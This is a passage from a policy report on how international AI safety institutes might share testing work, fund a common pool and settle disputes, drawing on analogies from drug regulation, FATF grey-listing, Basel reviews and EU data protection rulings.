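| Setting | Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit (how much text the agent may process) | From 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost none |
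| Attempts per task | From one to ten | Results became steadier up to five attempts, then little changed |
| Temperature (how random the output is) | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high settings; Model F hardly changed |
| Prompt | Extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect |

Repeated attempts mattered because the agents were inconsistent. In the easier set of 79 tasks, Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 39 tasks, and Model F for 45. Faulty tests also lowered the scores. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

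The temperature result shows how a joint report can go wrong. The detailed analysis found that Model E declined, but the list of key findings names Model F instead, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, repeats this. The analysis is more likely to be right because it contains the measurements, so anyone who reads only the summary will probably be misinformed about which model declined.

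The result on token limits is out of date for another reason. Models E and F gained almost nothing beyond a million tokens, but Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might benefit from more. Britain later gave a similar warning about low-budget tests.

No fourth exercise seems to have followed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found none published by October 2026, and the AI Security Institute did not mention one in its account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul. Members have tested newer models in pairs. According to *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024), Britain and the United States tested an Anthropic model together in 2024. They tested Kimi K3 together in 2026.

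### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each institute did in each exercise, producing 29 records. They distinguished authority over a test's design from control of the resources it needs, such as computing power and access to the model.

| Members | Exercises led | Exercises in which they ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| Japan, United States | 1 | 1 |
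| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| EU, France, South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| Canada, Kenya | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya's role grew from checking Kiswahili answers in the second exercise to writing ten fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the rules for scoring them. Of the four institutes that helped design the third exercise without leading it, only Kenya had no recorded model runs.

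Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give an institute authority over it. To evaluate independently, an institute also needs control over priorities, methods, publication and whether the work continues. More computing credits on the same terms would not give Kenya that control.

The evidence for who did what is fairly good, but it can't show why. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may describe the leads' work more fully than other members' and may omit some roles altogether. For instance, their record of the third exercise omits Canada's work on Telugu, though including it would not change Canada's position in the table. They also accept that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have specialised by agreement.

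Specialisation is a plausible explanation for Canada, a rich country with many AI researchers that could surely have run an open model if it had wanted to. Institutes have also switched roles, as France, South Korea and the EU ran models in the third exercise but not the second, while Japan did the reverse. The explanation is less convincing for Kenya, because an institute can choose to specialise only if it could have done the other job, and there is no public record of Kenya's institute having the computing resources to run the tests.

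Adan and colleagues also observe that automated judges did worst in the languages of participants with the least control, though they do not claim that one caused the other. The connection looks weak, because the judges also did badly in languages covered by countries that led the work. Singapore, which led it, covered Hindi, one of the three worst languages in the third exercise. In the second, the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, and Japan was a co-lead. A shortage of training data is a more likely cause of the poor results in Telugu and Kiswahili. But Kenya could have tried to improve the judge if it had been able to run the judge itself.

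### Joint work among regulators

Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, lets several countries review a cancer medicine at the same time. The company applies to the FDA and to partner agencies in countries such as Australia, Canada, Switzerland or Britain at about the same time. The FDA coordinates, the agencies discuss their questions, and each makes its own decision. Partners can join later or receive the FDA's finished review.

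In the first year, the FDA and its partners reported that the typical partner received its application 0.6 months after the FDA did. The median time to approval was 4.4 months for the partners and 4.2 for the FDA. Companies often apply in smaller markets much later than in the United States, so patients in those markets probably gained most from the earlier applications. But these were selected medicines, many of them promising, and would probably have moved quickly anyway. Agencies use Orbis because they get applications sooner and still make their own decisions. In return, they depend heavily on which medicines the FDA selects and how fast it works.

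Joint inspections of drug factories save less work than they seem to. Suppose two agencies would each send two inspectors to a factory for five days. If all four go together, the factory has one visit instead of two, but the agencies still spend 20 inspector-days. They save ten if each sends only one inspector, or if one agency inspects and the other reads its report.

Since 2008, European, American and Australian regulators have shared their plans for inspecting makers of active ingredients for medicines, and have done some inspections together. Between 2011 and 2016, the participants made about 1,300 inspections at some 460 factories of interest to more than one of them. Sharing plans and reports lets an agency cancel a trip, while a joint visit is more useful for learning. In another programme, run by the inspectors' association PIC/S, inspectors from three countries visit factories together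 to compare their inspection methods.

Joint supervisory teams have overseen large banks in the euro area since November 2014. Each team combines staff of the European Central Bank (ECB) with supervisors from the countries where the bank operates. An ECB coordinator, normally from outside the bank's home country, directs the work and moves to another bank after a few years. National staff contribute local knowledge and languages, and the ECB makes the final decisions.

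It is hard to tell whether the teams save time, because no comparable group of large banks stayed under purely national supervision. The teams need a lot of coordination. In 2016 the European Court of Auditors criticised the ECB for depending heavily on national authorities for staff and having too little control over the teams' composition and skills. The national authorities take part because EU law requires it.

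Joint operations between data protection authorities are optional and rare. Under Article 62 of the GDPR, staff from several authorities can investigate a company together, and an authority has a right to join if the case is likely to substantially affect many people in its country. But visiting staff can use investigative powers only as far as the host country's law allows, national procedures differ, and the host country is liable for damage the visitors cause. Preparing an operation can therefore take time that authorities would rather spend on the case. In 2020 the European Commission found that authorities had not made full use of joint operations.

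European data protection authorities have been more willing to work in parallel. Each year since 2022 they have chosen a common topic, and those that want to take part examine it in their own countries, under their own law, using shared questions. About thirty took part in 2025, when the topic was people's right to have their data erased.

AI safety institutes do not need legal powers to test a model together, so the main obstacle to GDPR joint operations hardly affects them. But no central authority can require them to take part, as one can for bank supervisors under EU law. Orbis suits them best because agencies join when it helps them and still make their own decisions. The closest equivalent for AI would be a developer giving several institutes the same model on the same day.

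### Designing the next exercise

Suppose the members next want to know whether the safeguards of two agents already on the market hold in ten languages.

The second exercise showed that a shared platform saves time, but if the members had used only one platform in the first exercise, they might have missed Singapore's error. They can run the full test on one platform and repeat 50 tasks on another. If the main platform misreads 6% of answers, roughly the size of Singapore's error, the 50 tasks will include at least one misread answer about 95% of the time. The two teams have to compare the answers one by one, because a difference of a few points in the total scores could be chance.

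Each participant should be able to run at least part of the test itself. Running Kenya's ten fraud tasks five times each on two models, in Kiswahili, would take only 100 runs. A small institute could rent the computing power or have another member pay for it. It could also bring in outside researchers, as Australia did from five organisations in the third exercise. If an institute prefers to translate and review, the report should record that it declined to run the model. Readers could then tell whether it chose to specialise or was excluded, which they cannot tell from the reports so far.

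Giving every institute direct access to an unreleased model would be unwise, because each additional institute adds a risk of leaks and the developer may refuse. For these models, the members should limit access to a lead and a second tester, and use joint exercises to prepare the testing methods.

Adan and colleagues want every participant to lead the testing for at least one category of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring. This would give each institute real control, but ten participants would need ten separate parts, and the results would be hard to compare. Rotating the lead is more practical. Britain and Singapore have led parts of all three exercises, so one of them could become deputy next time while Canada or Kenya leads the language tests. The first exercise under a new lead will probably take longer, and members should allow for that. Otherwise, they will keep choosing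 the same two institutes because they are quick.

Participants should be able to publish their own results and keep using the tasks and tools they helped to build. They could all receive a draft of the joint report, and after 30 days any institute could publish its own part, leaving out material that would help attackers. This would protect the exercise if one government told its institute to stop publishing. It would also let an institute that disagreed with the lead's analysis explain why.

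The members should also name the models they test, as Canada's institute has since advised. In the third exercise they withheld the names of even the open models, so an outsider who noticed the contradiction about temperature could not download Model E and check.

### Signs that an exercise is only ceremonial

A joint exercise can produce a long report and publicity without changing how any participant tests. These signs help to tell whether testing has changed.

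| Sign | The three exercises |
|---|---|
| No government needs the result for a decision | True, because the aim was to study methods |
| The schedule follows diplomatic meetings | All three reports accompanied one |
| The same institutes always lead | Largely true |
| Nobody outside can repeat the test | True of the third, because the models have no names |
| Members learn nothing that changes the next exercise | False |
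| No member cancels a test of its own afterwards | No cancellations reported |

The fifth row is the best evidence that the exercises were worthwhile. After the first exercise, the members agreed on a shared platform for the cyber tests. After the second, they added another automated judge and stopped showing its verdicts on the reviewers' main worksheet, where they might have influenced the reviewers.

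The last row matters more for dividing the work. Institutes may learn a lot from a joint exercise, but it saves them no effort if it only adds to what they already do at home. Before the next exercise begins, each member could name one test it will drop if the joint result is good enough. If no member can name one, they should describe the exercise as training and keep it small.

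## Making members contribute

Britain and Singapore have led parts of every joint exercise so far, and no rule requires other members to take a turn. Regulators have tried to get reluctant members to contribute by paying them, grading them in public, tying their rights to duties, and charging them for a common fund. All of these would be harder for the Network, which has no fee income, has no way to punish members, and can't easily do without Britain or the United States.

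### Paying for assessments

EMA passes much of each drug company's fee to the national agencies that do the assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/568 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets the rates, which have applied since January 2025 and can rise with inflation.

| Type of medicine | Company pays | Rapporteur's agency gets | Co-rapporteur's agency gets | Safety rapporteur's agency gets |
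|---|---|---|---|---|
| New active substance | €865,200 | €272,200 | €237,100 | €25,500 |
| Biosimilar | €732,400 | €296,200 | €190,000 | €24,300 |
| Generic | €177,900 | €78,300 | — | €3,900 |

The national agencies share 62% of the fee for a new substance. The rates depend on the estimated workload, so leading on a biosimilar pays more than leading on a new substance, although the new substance probably brings more prestige. Every country gets the same rates, and EMA normally pays them in full even if the company gets a discount, so an agency doesn't lose money by taking on a medicine from a small firm.

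EMA paid the agencies €234.7 million in 2025, a third more than in 2024. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament seal a compromise* explains that legislators raised the rates to cover the agencies' full costs and help them keep qualified staff.

Five of the 29 countries received 48% of the money in 2025, according to EMA's breakdown: Germany (€30.9 million), the Netherlands (€26.4 million), Sweden (€22.3 million), France (€18.0 million) and Denmark (€14.5 million). Romania, with nearly twice Sweden's population, received less than €1 million, and Cyprus received €3,500. But small countries can do well, as Estonia did with €2.6 million, more than Romania, Greece and Bulgaria together.

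Payment has therefore not spread the work evenly. Every agency can earn the same rates, but only if it already has the assessors to win assignments. Agencies also keep earning from assignments they won in the past, because €84.6 million of the 2025 total was annual pay, mostly for supervising medicines already on the market. But the income helps keen agencies in small countries employ more experts than their own markets would justify. It is too early to tell whether the higher rates will draw in the agencies that do little.

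A fixed rate also can't ensure equal effort. The rapporteur's and co-rapporteur's agencies each get €57,300 for assessing an application to add a new use to a medicine. In EMA's 2025 sample, rapporteurs spent an average of 277 hours on these applications, and co-rapporteurs spent 135. The sample covered only ten rapporteur and three co-rapporteur assessments, and EMA warns that it is not fully representative.

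The institutes could not raise money the same way, because developers can refuse testing, and a bill would give them another reason to do so. But governments could pay each other a fixed price for particular jobs. A price that covered a test in London would buy much more staff time in Nairobi, so Kenya's institute could afford to run Kiswahili tests itself. Payment also suits jobs that no institute would do for its own sake, such as the Bengali test. Payment would have little influence on Britain or the United States, since neither would change its policy for the price of a few tests.

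### How countries grade each other on money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF and its regional partners use experts from other governments to review more than 200 jurisdictions. A review, called a mutual evaluation, follows these steps.

1. The country sends in its laws and other evidence, and the experts compare them with FATF's 40 recommendations.
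2. The experts visit for about two weeks and interview officials, police, prosecutors and banks.
3. They draft a report with two sets of grades. One grades the country's rules against each recommendation, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The other grades 11 practical outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers, from "high" to "low".
4. The country comments on the draft. Delegates from other governments debate the disputed grades at a plenary meeting and adopt the report, which FATF then publishes.
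5. A country with enough poor grades usually gets a year to improve. If it does too little, FATF agrees an action plan with it and puts it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.
6. FATF removes the country once it has completed the plan and a visit has confirmed the changes.

Algeria committed to a plan in October 2024. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, published in February 2026, reports that the plenary judged the plan substantially complete. FATF took Algeria off the monitoring list in June after a visit, 20 months after the commitment (FATF, 2026). Vietnam has been slower. In October FATF warned that it would consider further steps unless Vietnam made tangible improvements by the next plenary, according to the Finnish financial supervisor (FIN-FSA, *International cooperation*). FATF also has a blacklist of countries that do not cooperate, and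 it asks other governments to take measures against them.

### What a public listing does

The pressure on a grey-listed country comes from foreign banks and investors, which may treat it as risky and do less business there. The list itself does not restrict payments.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Their statistical method selected relevant controls, such as global interest rates and the country's growth, from a large set. On average, capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP when FATF gray-listed a country. Because they compared quarterly flows with quarterly GDP, a country that produces $100 billion a year would receive about $1.9 billion less in a quarter.

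Newer estimates of the effect are smaller. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated a fall in inflows of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or about $325 million to $650 million for the same country. They tried to separate the effect of listing from that of changes banks had already made during the evaluation, which may explain part of the difference. Some earlier studies found little or no effect. Listing probably reduces inflows, but it is hard to say by how much.

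The losses also outlast the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows recovered by only 40–70% after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The harm was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Other research they cite links listing to less development aid, so a poor country may lose money it needs to improve its controls.

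Critics also say that reviews encourage box-ticking. A government can improve its grade by passing a law it never enforces, and Lagarda and Verastegui cite an argument that listing traps developing countries in "cycles of superficial compliance". FATF grades practical outcomes partly to prevent this, and emphasizes them more in its current round of reviews. But the studies of capital flows show only that listing is costly, not that it reduces money laundering.

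FATF has partly accepted the objection about poor countries. In October 2024 it decided that it would not normally consider the least developed countries for listing unless they posed a significant risk, and would give those it did consider two years to improve instead of one. The change does not help Kenya, which has been on the grey list since February 2024, because Kenya is not one of the least developed countries.

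The institutes could copy the reviews, but no bank would punish an institute for a bad grade. Developers might offer a badly graded institute fewer models, which would leave it less able to contribute. Reviewers should therefore grade members on whether they kept their promises rather than on how advanced their institutes are. A small institute that promised 50 checked translations and delivered them should get a better grade than a large one that promised four cyber tests and delivered one.

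### When a large member gets a poor grade

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has reviewed its members' banking rules since 2012. A team from other members compares a country's rules with the agreed standard, uses data from banks to estimate how much each difference matters, and gives one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The country can correct its rules during the review. Switzerland and China did so and received the top grade.

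In December 2014 reviewers graded the EU materially non-compliant. Among other things, they objected to an exemption that let banks hold less capital against some derivatives with non-financial companies, and to a discount on the capital that banks needed for loans to small businesses. The EU kept the exemption, and in 2019 it extended the discount to larger loans. Other countries did not shut out European banks in response. Doing so would have harmed their own economies too.

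The United States has had a similar experience with FATF. In 2016 FATF gave US rules on identifying a company's real owners the lowest grade. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the grade in March 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting. FATF never put the United States on the grey list.

In both cases domestic politics mattered more than the grade. A review can still give people who already want their government to do more an argument to use. Members of Congress have pressed the White House to let CAISI publish its research, and could cite a review that found promised reports missing. But an administration already suspicious of foreign testers might take offence and leave. Letting a member correct problems before publication, as the Basel Committee does, would reduce that risk without hiding a refusal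 to act.

### Tying rights to duties

In the three tiers of membership that Adan and colleagues proposed, members with more duties also have more rights.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Take part in all activities, lead groups, help run the Network |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is still new | Join working groups, use some resources, observe decisions | Contribute to groups and share relevant information |
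| Observer | Other countries, companies, universities and international organisations | Join particular projects, use some resources | Give expert advice and support public engagement |

Core members would also need strong cybersecurity, since they would have access to everything the Network shares.

The scheme gives countries a reason to build a proper institute, but much less reason to keep contributing once they have one. A rich country with an established institute would qualify as a core member even if it did little for the others, unless the members were willing to demote it, and they would find it very hard to demote the United States. The entry rule could also encourage governments to set up token offices. Adan and colleagues recognise that it might be wasteful for every country to create an institute to join, and mention regional institutes as an alternative.

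A more serious objection is that tiers shut out the institutes that most need help. If Kenya became an associate, it could lose its vote and access to some shared resources, which would make it harder to reach the core tier. Its institute has already taken part in joint tests, but there is no record that it had a chance to run the models. Adan and colleagues propose reducing the problem by using joint funds to pay for members that cannot afford to take part.

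FATF lets some countries take part without full membership. Kenya attends its meetings as a guest, and Nigeria and Jamaica also became guests in October 2025, according to FATF (2025). Kenya was on the grey list at the time, so criticism of its controls did not prevent it from attending.

The Network would do better to tie rights to projects than to rank countries. An institute that helps build a set of cyber tests would get a say in the next version and, if its security is good enough, access to the unpublished questions. A newcomer could earn the same rights by translating or checking answers. All ten members would still have an equal say in the Network's general decisions. Members would have a reason to contribute because they could lose rights they want, but this incentive would be weak for an institute that can build equally good tests alone.

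### Sharing the cost of a common fund

Many international organisations charge their members assessed contributions, which are required payments set by a formula. The United Nations bases its formula mainly on national income, with discounts for poorer countries, a small minimum and a maximum of 22% of the budget. Adan and colleagues suggested that the Network might start with voluntary payments and eventually use a formula based on factors such as GDP.

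Suppose the ten members want to raise $10 million a year. The table uses rounded 2024 GDP figures as a measure of national income. The EU's share leaves out France, which pays separately.

| Member | Equal shares | By national income | By income, with a 22% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1m | $4.65m | $2.20m |
| European Union | $1m | $2.58m | $2.20m |
| Japan | $1m | $0.64m | $1.29m |
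| Britain | $1m | $0.57m | $1.16m |
| France | $1m | $0.51m | $1.03m |
| Canada | $1m | $0.35m | $0.71m |
| South Korea | $1m | $0.30m | $0.61m |
| Australia | $1m | $0.29m | $0.58m |
| Singapore | $1m | $0.09m | $0.18m |
| Kenya | $1m | $0.02m | $0.04m |

Relative to the size of their economies, equal shares would be about 240 times as heavy for Kenya as for the United States. Dividing the cost by national income would fix this, but the American share would then equal nearly half of CAISI's $10 million budget, while Britain's would be less than 1% of its institute's. The United States would have to find new money or take it from its own testers. Charging members according to their institutes' budgets would be easier to afford, but it would penalise governments for funding their institutes well.

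The fund would also depend on its largest payer. If the United States refused to pay under the uncapped formula, the others would have to raise their payments by 87% or manage with little more than half the money. Taking away its vote might not persuade it to pay. The United States stopped paying its 22% share of UNESCO's budget in 2011, after the organisation admitted Palestine, and lost its vote two years later. It did not return as a paying member until 2023.

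A maximum share limits the damage, and so does a smaller fund. With a fund of $1 million a year and the 22% maximum, the United States would pay $220,000 and Kenya about $4,000. The fund could pay for a few neglected tests and some computing time for small institutes. Members should commit the money only after it arrives, so that a late payment delays the next project but doesn't stop one already under way.

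### What to count as a contribution

Most contributions to the Network will be work rather than money. CSIS pointed out that cooperation takes staff time and capacity from every partner. Members will want credit for this work and will be tempted to exaggerate it.

| Contribution | How a member could inflate it | When to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests built | Split one test into five, or rename an old one | Another institute has run it and learned something from it |
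| Staff lent | Send inexperienced people, or count days at conferences | The host confirms the days and the work done |
| Languages covered | Translate English questions by machine and leave them unchecked | Speakers of the language have checked samples of the questions and the scores |
| Computing power | Offer idle machines that nobody can use, at a high price | Others have used it, valued at the lowest commercial price |

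Two institutes could still vouch for each other's poor work as a favour. To discourage this, a third institute could check one randomly chosen item from each member every year.

The members should avoid adding all contributions into one score. They would have to decide how many days of staff time equal a Bengali test, and each would argue for the rate that suited it. Any fixed rate would also encourage members to make whichever contribution earned the most points for the least effort.

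Each member could instead promise to do a few specific jobs at the start of the year. Britain might promise four cyber tests and two engineers for three months, and Kenya might promise a Kiswahili test and people to check the scores. At the end of the year, two other members would review the results and publicly mark each promise as "delivered", "late", "blocked" or "dropped". "Blocked" would mean that a government or developer had refused access to the model.

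Members could get around this by promising very little. The Network could expose that by publishing each member's promises beside its budget and staff numbers. It should also let members ask each other to take on particular jobs before the promises become final, so that an institute with a hundred testers would have to explain why it could not spare one of them.

A member that broke its promises two years in a row could lose its turn to lead and its access to new unpublished test questions. It should still receive urgent safety warnings, because withholding them would endanger people who have no say in what their institute does. These penalties might work on a medium-sized institute that depends on shared tests, but the United States could probably ignore them. The other members would do better to ask it for work that also serves its own interests, such as testing Chinese open models, and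 to have another institute ready to take over.

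## Settling disagreements

Institutes that keep all their promises can still disagree about what their results mean. EU regulators settle such disputes by voting, by asking a scientific committee, or by calling in a mediator who can impose a solution. AI safety institutes cannot impose anything on each other, so they need a procedure that ends by a set deadline even if nobody changes their mind.

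### Three kinds of dispute

| Dispute | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What a test found | One institute reports that a model completes 64% of hacking tasks, another 41% | Comparing records and repeating the test |
| What level of risk is acceptable | Both accept a score of 60%, but only one government wants to delay the model | A decision by each government |
| Who has jurisdiction | Two institutes both claim the lead on a model | A rule agreed in advance |

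Institutes can easily mistake a disagreement about how much risk to accept for one about test results. If a government already wants to delay a model, its institute has a reason to defend the higher score, and may do so without noticing. Someone from a third institute can ask each side whether it would change its advice if the other's score proved right. If neither would, more testing will not settle the disagreement.

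Governments have barely begun to agree on acceptable risk. In the Paris Declaration of November 2026, the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, but Stanciuc pointed out that they set no shared risk limits. The text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs leaves safety standards to "competent national authorities", so two countries can still set different limits. These differences matter most for open models, which people everywhere can download once one country allows their release.

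Institutes should have fewer disputes over jurisdiction than regulators do, because two institutes can test the same released model without interfering with each other. If two institutes want to lead testing of an unreleased model, and the member that decides between bids has not chosen within three days, they can draw lots.

### How consensus becomes a trap

The members decide by consensus unless some of them opt into a project of their own. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, showed how this can go wrong. Scharpf, a German political scientist, wanted to explain why the European Community of the time neither fell apart nor made much progress, and found similar problems in West Germany's federal system. Both systems met two conditions:

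- Central decisions depended directly on the agreement of member governments.
- That agreement had to be unanimous or nearly so.

The effect of these conditions depends on what happens when members fail to agree. If they have no common policy yet, each follows its own. Once they have one, it stays in force until they agree to change it, so a single government that still likes it can block the others. The Community's farm policy, for example, guaranteed prices well above world levels, which produced huge surpluses that taxpayers had to pay to buy and store. Many people considered the policy a failure, but the governments could agree only on limited reforms.

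Governments could escape the trap by giving up their vetoes, but each prefers to keep its own. Scharpf observed that the governments least keen on European integration would rather accept a policy compromise they disliked than weaken their control over later decisions. Gradual reform therefore fails, and only a large change or an outside shock is likely to end the arrangement. The trap is weaker where members share goals and try to solve problems together instead of bargaining. Scharpf excluded one-off decisions and groups that members can easily leave from his argument.

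The Network meets both conditions, but its members currently lose little when they fail to agree. When they could not settle on a report template in San Diego, each institute could keep using its own. The danger will grow if they come to depend on something that can be changed only if all ten agree. Suppose they adopt a common hacking test, drop their own, and then find that new models solve nearly all of it. A member whose developers look good on the common test could block a replacement. An expiry date would prevent this, because the test would lapse unless the members renewed it, so a member that wanted to keep it would have to persuade the others.

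### What a vote would change

Suppose each of the ten members accepts a proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten accept is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If seven votes are enough, the chance that the proposal passes is about 99% (5.7% + 19.4% + 38.7% + 34.9% for exactly seven, eight, nine and ten acceptances).

| Votes needed | Each member accepts with probability 0.9 | Each member accepts with probability 0.8 |
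|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 11% |
| 9 | 74% | 38% |
| 7 | 99% | 88% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 97% |

If ten members each independently accept a proposal with probability 0.9, allowing one dissenter more than doubles its chance of passing compared with requiring unanimity. A lower threshold also makes one reluctant member matter much less. If one member's probability of accepting is only 0.3, the proposal passes about 12% of the time under unanimity, but about 96% under a seven-vote rule.

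Real members don't decide independently. If they tend to like or dislike the same proposals, they will reach unanimity more often than the table suggests. They can also redraft a text until all ten accept it, as they did with the eight points from San Diego. Requiring consensus may therefore lead to vague wording more often than to outright failure.

A vote also cannot make the losing side do anything. If seven members voted that the American institute should publish its research, the White House could ignore them. Voting suits decisions that the majority can carry out alone, such as issuing guidance under the names of the members that accept it. Voting can even help a reluctant government. Scharpf noted that European governments sometimes preferred losing a vote to formally agreeing to an unpopular decision they could not prevent.

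### How European regulators overrule one of their own

EU data protection authorities have to obey such votes. Under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the heads of the national authorities, can issue a decision that binds the authorities in a dispute.

1. The lead authority investigates a company and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
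2. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection, which must explain the mistake and the risk it poses to people's rights.
3. The lead authority revises the draft or, if it will not follow the objection, refers the dispute to the Board.
4. Once the Board's chair and the lead authority agree that the file is complete, the Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority. The chair can add a second month if the case is complex.
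5. If the Board still has no decision, it has two more weeks to reach one by simple majority. The chair's vote breaks a tie.
6. The lead authority issues its final decision within a month, following the Board's ruling.

The fifth step prevents deadlock, because a minority can delay a ruling but cannot block it.

An authority that cannot wait may impose temporary measures in its own country for up to three months and ask the Board for an urgent ruling, which takes two weeks and needs only a simple majority. Hamburg's authority tried this in 2021 to stop Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts its first urgent binding decision*, the Board found that the evidence showed neither an infringement nor urgency. It told the Irish authority to investigate instead of taking final measures, as the EDPB recorded. Norway succeeded in 2023 after it banned Meta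 from using people's online behaviour to target advertising without their consent. The Board told Ireland to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

The Board's rulings have led to much larger fines. In the cases below, Ireland was the lead authority and other authorities objected to its draft.

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021: unclear information for users | €30–50 million | €225 million |
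| Facebook, January 2023: legal basis for personalised advertising | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook, May 2023: sending Europeans' data to the United States | None | €1.2 billion |

In the WhatsApp case, the EDPB made Ireland change its findings on transparency and the way it calculated the fine. In the advertising case, the EDPB rejected Ireland's view that Facebook could rely on its contract with users as a legal basis. In the data transfer case, Ireland thought an order to stop the transfers was enough, but the EDPB also required a fine and told Ireland to start its calculation at 20% to 100% of the legal maximum.

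A host authority can therefore get a lenient home authority overruled if it wins a vote. But the Board was interpreting a law that binds all its members, whereas institutes that disagreed about acceptable risk would have no such law.

### Delays before and after a ruling

By July 2026 the Board had published ten rulings on objections to draft decisions, and two urgent ones. Ireland was the lead authority in eight of the ten. The Board issued none in 2024 or 2025.

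The latest ruling shows how much time can pass outside the official deadlines. In August 2021 the campaign group noyb complained to the Austrian authority, on behalf of one person, about cookie banners on the website of the Belgian broadcaster VRT. The Belgian authority took the lead and proposed dismissing the complaint as an abuse of the right to complain, largely because a Belgian court had taken that view in a very similar case. The Austrian authority objected.

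| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Austria objects to the Belgian draft |
| 17 October 2025 | Belgium announces that it will not follow the objection |
| 31 March 2026 | The Board's chair and Belgium declare the file complete |
| 28 May 2026 | The Board rules |

Most of the dates in the table come from the ruling (EDPB, 2026), which also describes the translations and extra submissions that delayed the case. The Board met its two-month deadline, but the whole dispute lasted more than eight months. In July, the EDPB (2026) announced that it had instructed Belgium to examine the complaint and write a new draft. Almost five years after the complaint, no authority had decided whether the banners were legal. The Belgian data protection authority nevertheless welcomed the ruling for the legal certainty it provided. An authority may welcome an outside decision when its own courts and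 its foreign counterparts pull it in different directions.

Court challenges can add years. WhatsApp sued the Board over the 2021 ruling, but the EU's General Court dismissed the case, reasoning that the company could challenge only the Irish decision that followed. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice reversed the dismissal because Ireland had no discretion over the points the Board had settled, according to National Law Review's *EDPB Binding Decisions Can Be Challenged Directly by Organizations Before EU Courts* (2026). It had taken four and a half years to establish that WhatsApp could sue, and the case then went back to the General Court. Ireland's authority also sued over instructions in three rulings to investigate Meta further, and lost in January 2025.

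The EU's 2025 regulation on GDPR procedure, which applies from 2 April 2027, should help with the earlier stages. Lead authorities will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, or 12 months in simple cases, with an extension of up to 12 months in complex ones. They will also have to send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that the others can disagree before the lead authority has spent a year on the case. The regulation doesn't change the Board's voting rules.

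### Narrow objections and a mediator with power

Under the EU's decentralised procedure for approving drugs, national regulators can object only over a potential serious risk to public health. They then have 60 days to settle the dispute in a coordination group. If they fail, the European Medicines Agency's scientific committee normally has another 60 days to give an opinion, by majority vote if necessary. The European Commission then turns that opinion into a decision that binds the countries.

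Countries that accept the original assessment can approve the medicine while the others argue. The Network could copy this rule immediately. If one institute disputes a lead's report, members that find the report convincing should be free to use it.

When two national bank supervisors disagree about a bank that operates in both countries, the European Banking Authority (EBA) can set a deadline for a settlement and help them negotiate. If they fail, it can impose a solution on matters where EU law gives it that power. If a supervisor then disobeys, the EBA can in some cases give orders to the bank directly. The EBA has rarely gone beyond negotiation, but in 2018 it ruled on a disagreement between the EU's Single Resolution Board and Romania's central bank about planning for the possible failure of a banking group.

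### Does rare use mean success?

A power to issue rulings that regulators rarely use may be working well, because people who expect to lose tend to settle first. It may also be so slow or awkward that nobody bothers with it. The number of rulings alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

In 2025 data protection authorities reached hundreds of final decisions under the lead-authority system without a binding ruling from the Board. This is probably partly because Ireland and the other authorities had learned from earlier cases what the Board would accept. Ireland's backlog may also have kept disputes away from the Board, because other authorities can't object to a case until it reaches a draft decision.

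For banks, weakness seems the more likely explanation. A board of national supervisors makes the EBA's rulings, so a supervisor that complains is asking colleagues to rule against one of their own, and may itself face a complaint later. The European Central Bank also now supervises the largest euro-area banks, which leaves fewer disputes to settle.

Counting objections as well as rulings would help to tell these explanations apart. If authorities object to 30 of 100 drafts and the lead authorities revise 29 of those 30, the threat of a ruling is probably working. If they object to only one, they may agree with the other 99 or may have stopped reading them. Someone outside the system could find out which by checking a sample of the drafts. The Network's members should keep the same records, including records of disputes that two institutes settle between themselves.

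### A procedure without binding powers

When two institutes disagree, neither can threaten the other with a ruling, but they can set a date for publishing both versions. An institute that has made a mistake would then have good reason to find it before that date.

The procedure has to fit within the time before a model's release. In the earlier example of a model offered 42 days before release, the first reports arrive on day 22. A 14-day dispute that begins then ends on day 36, which leaves the developer six days to act on the result.

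| Day of the dispute | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | One institute declares a dispute and states what advice would change if its own result is right |
| 3 | Both hand over their logs, settings and scoring rules |
| 8 | Both rerun the test with settings they have agreed on |
| 12 | If the results still differ, a third institute reports |
| 14 | The coordinator releases one joint statement or two separate ones |

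The day 0 requirement serves the same purpose as the limits on objections to draft decisions and drug assessments. If two scores differ by four points but the difference wouldn't change what anyone does, the institutes can note it and move on.

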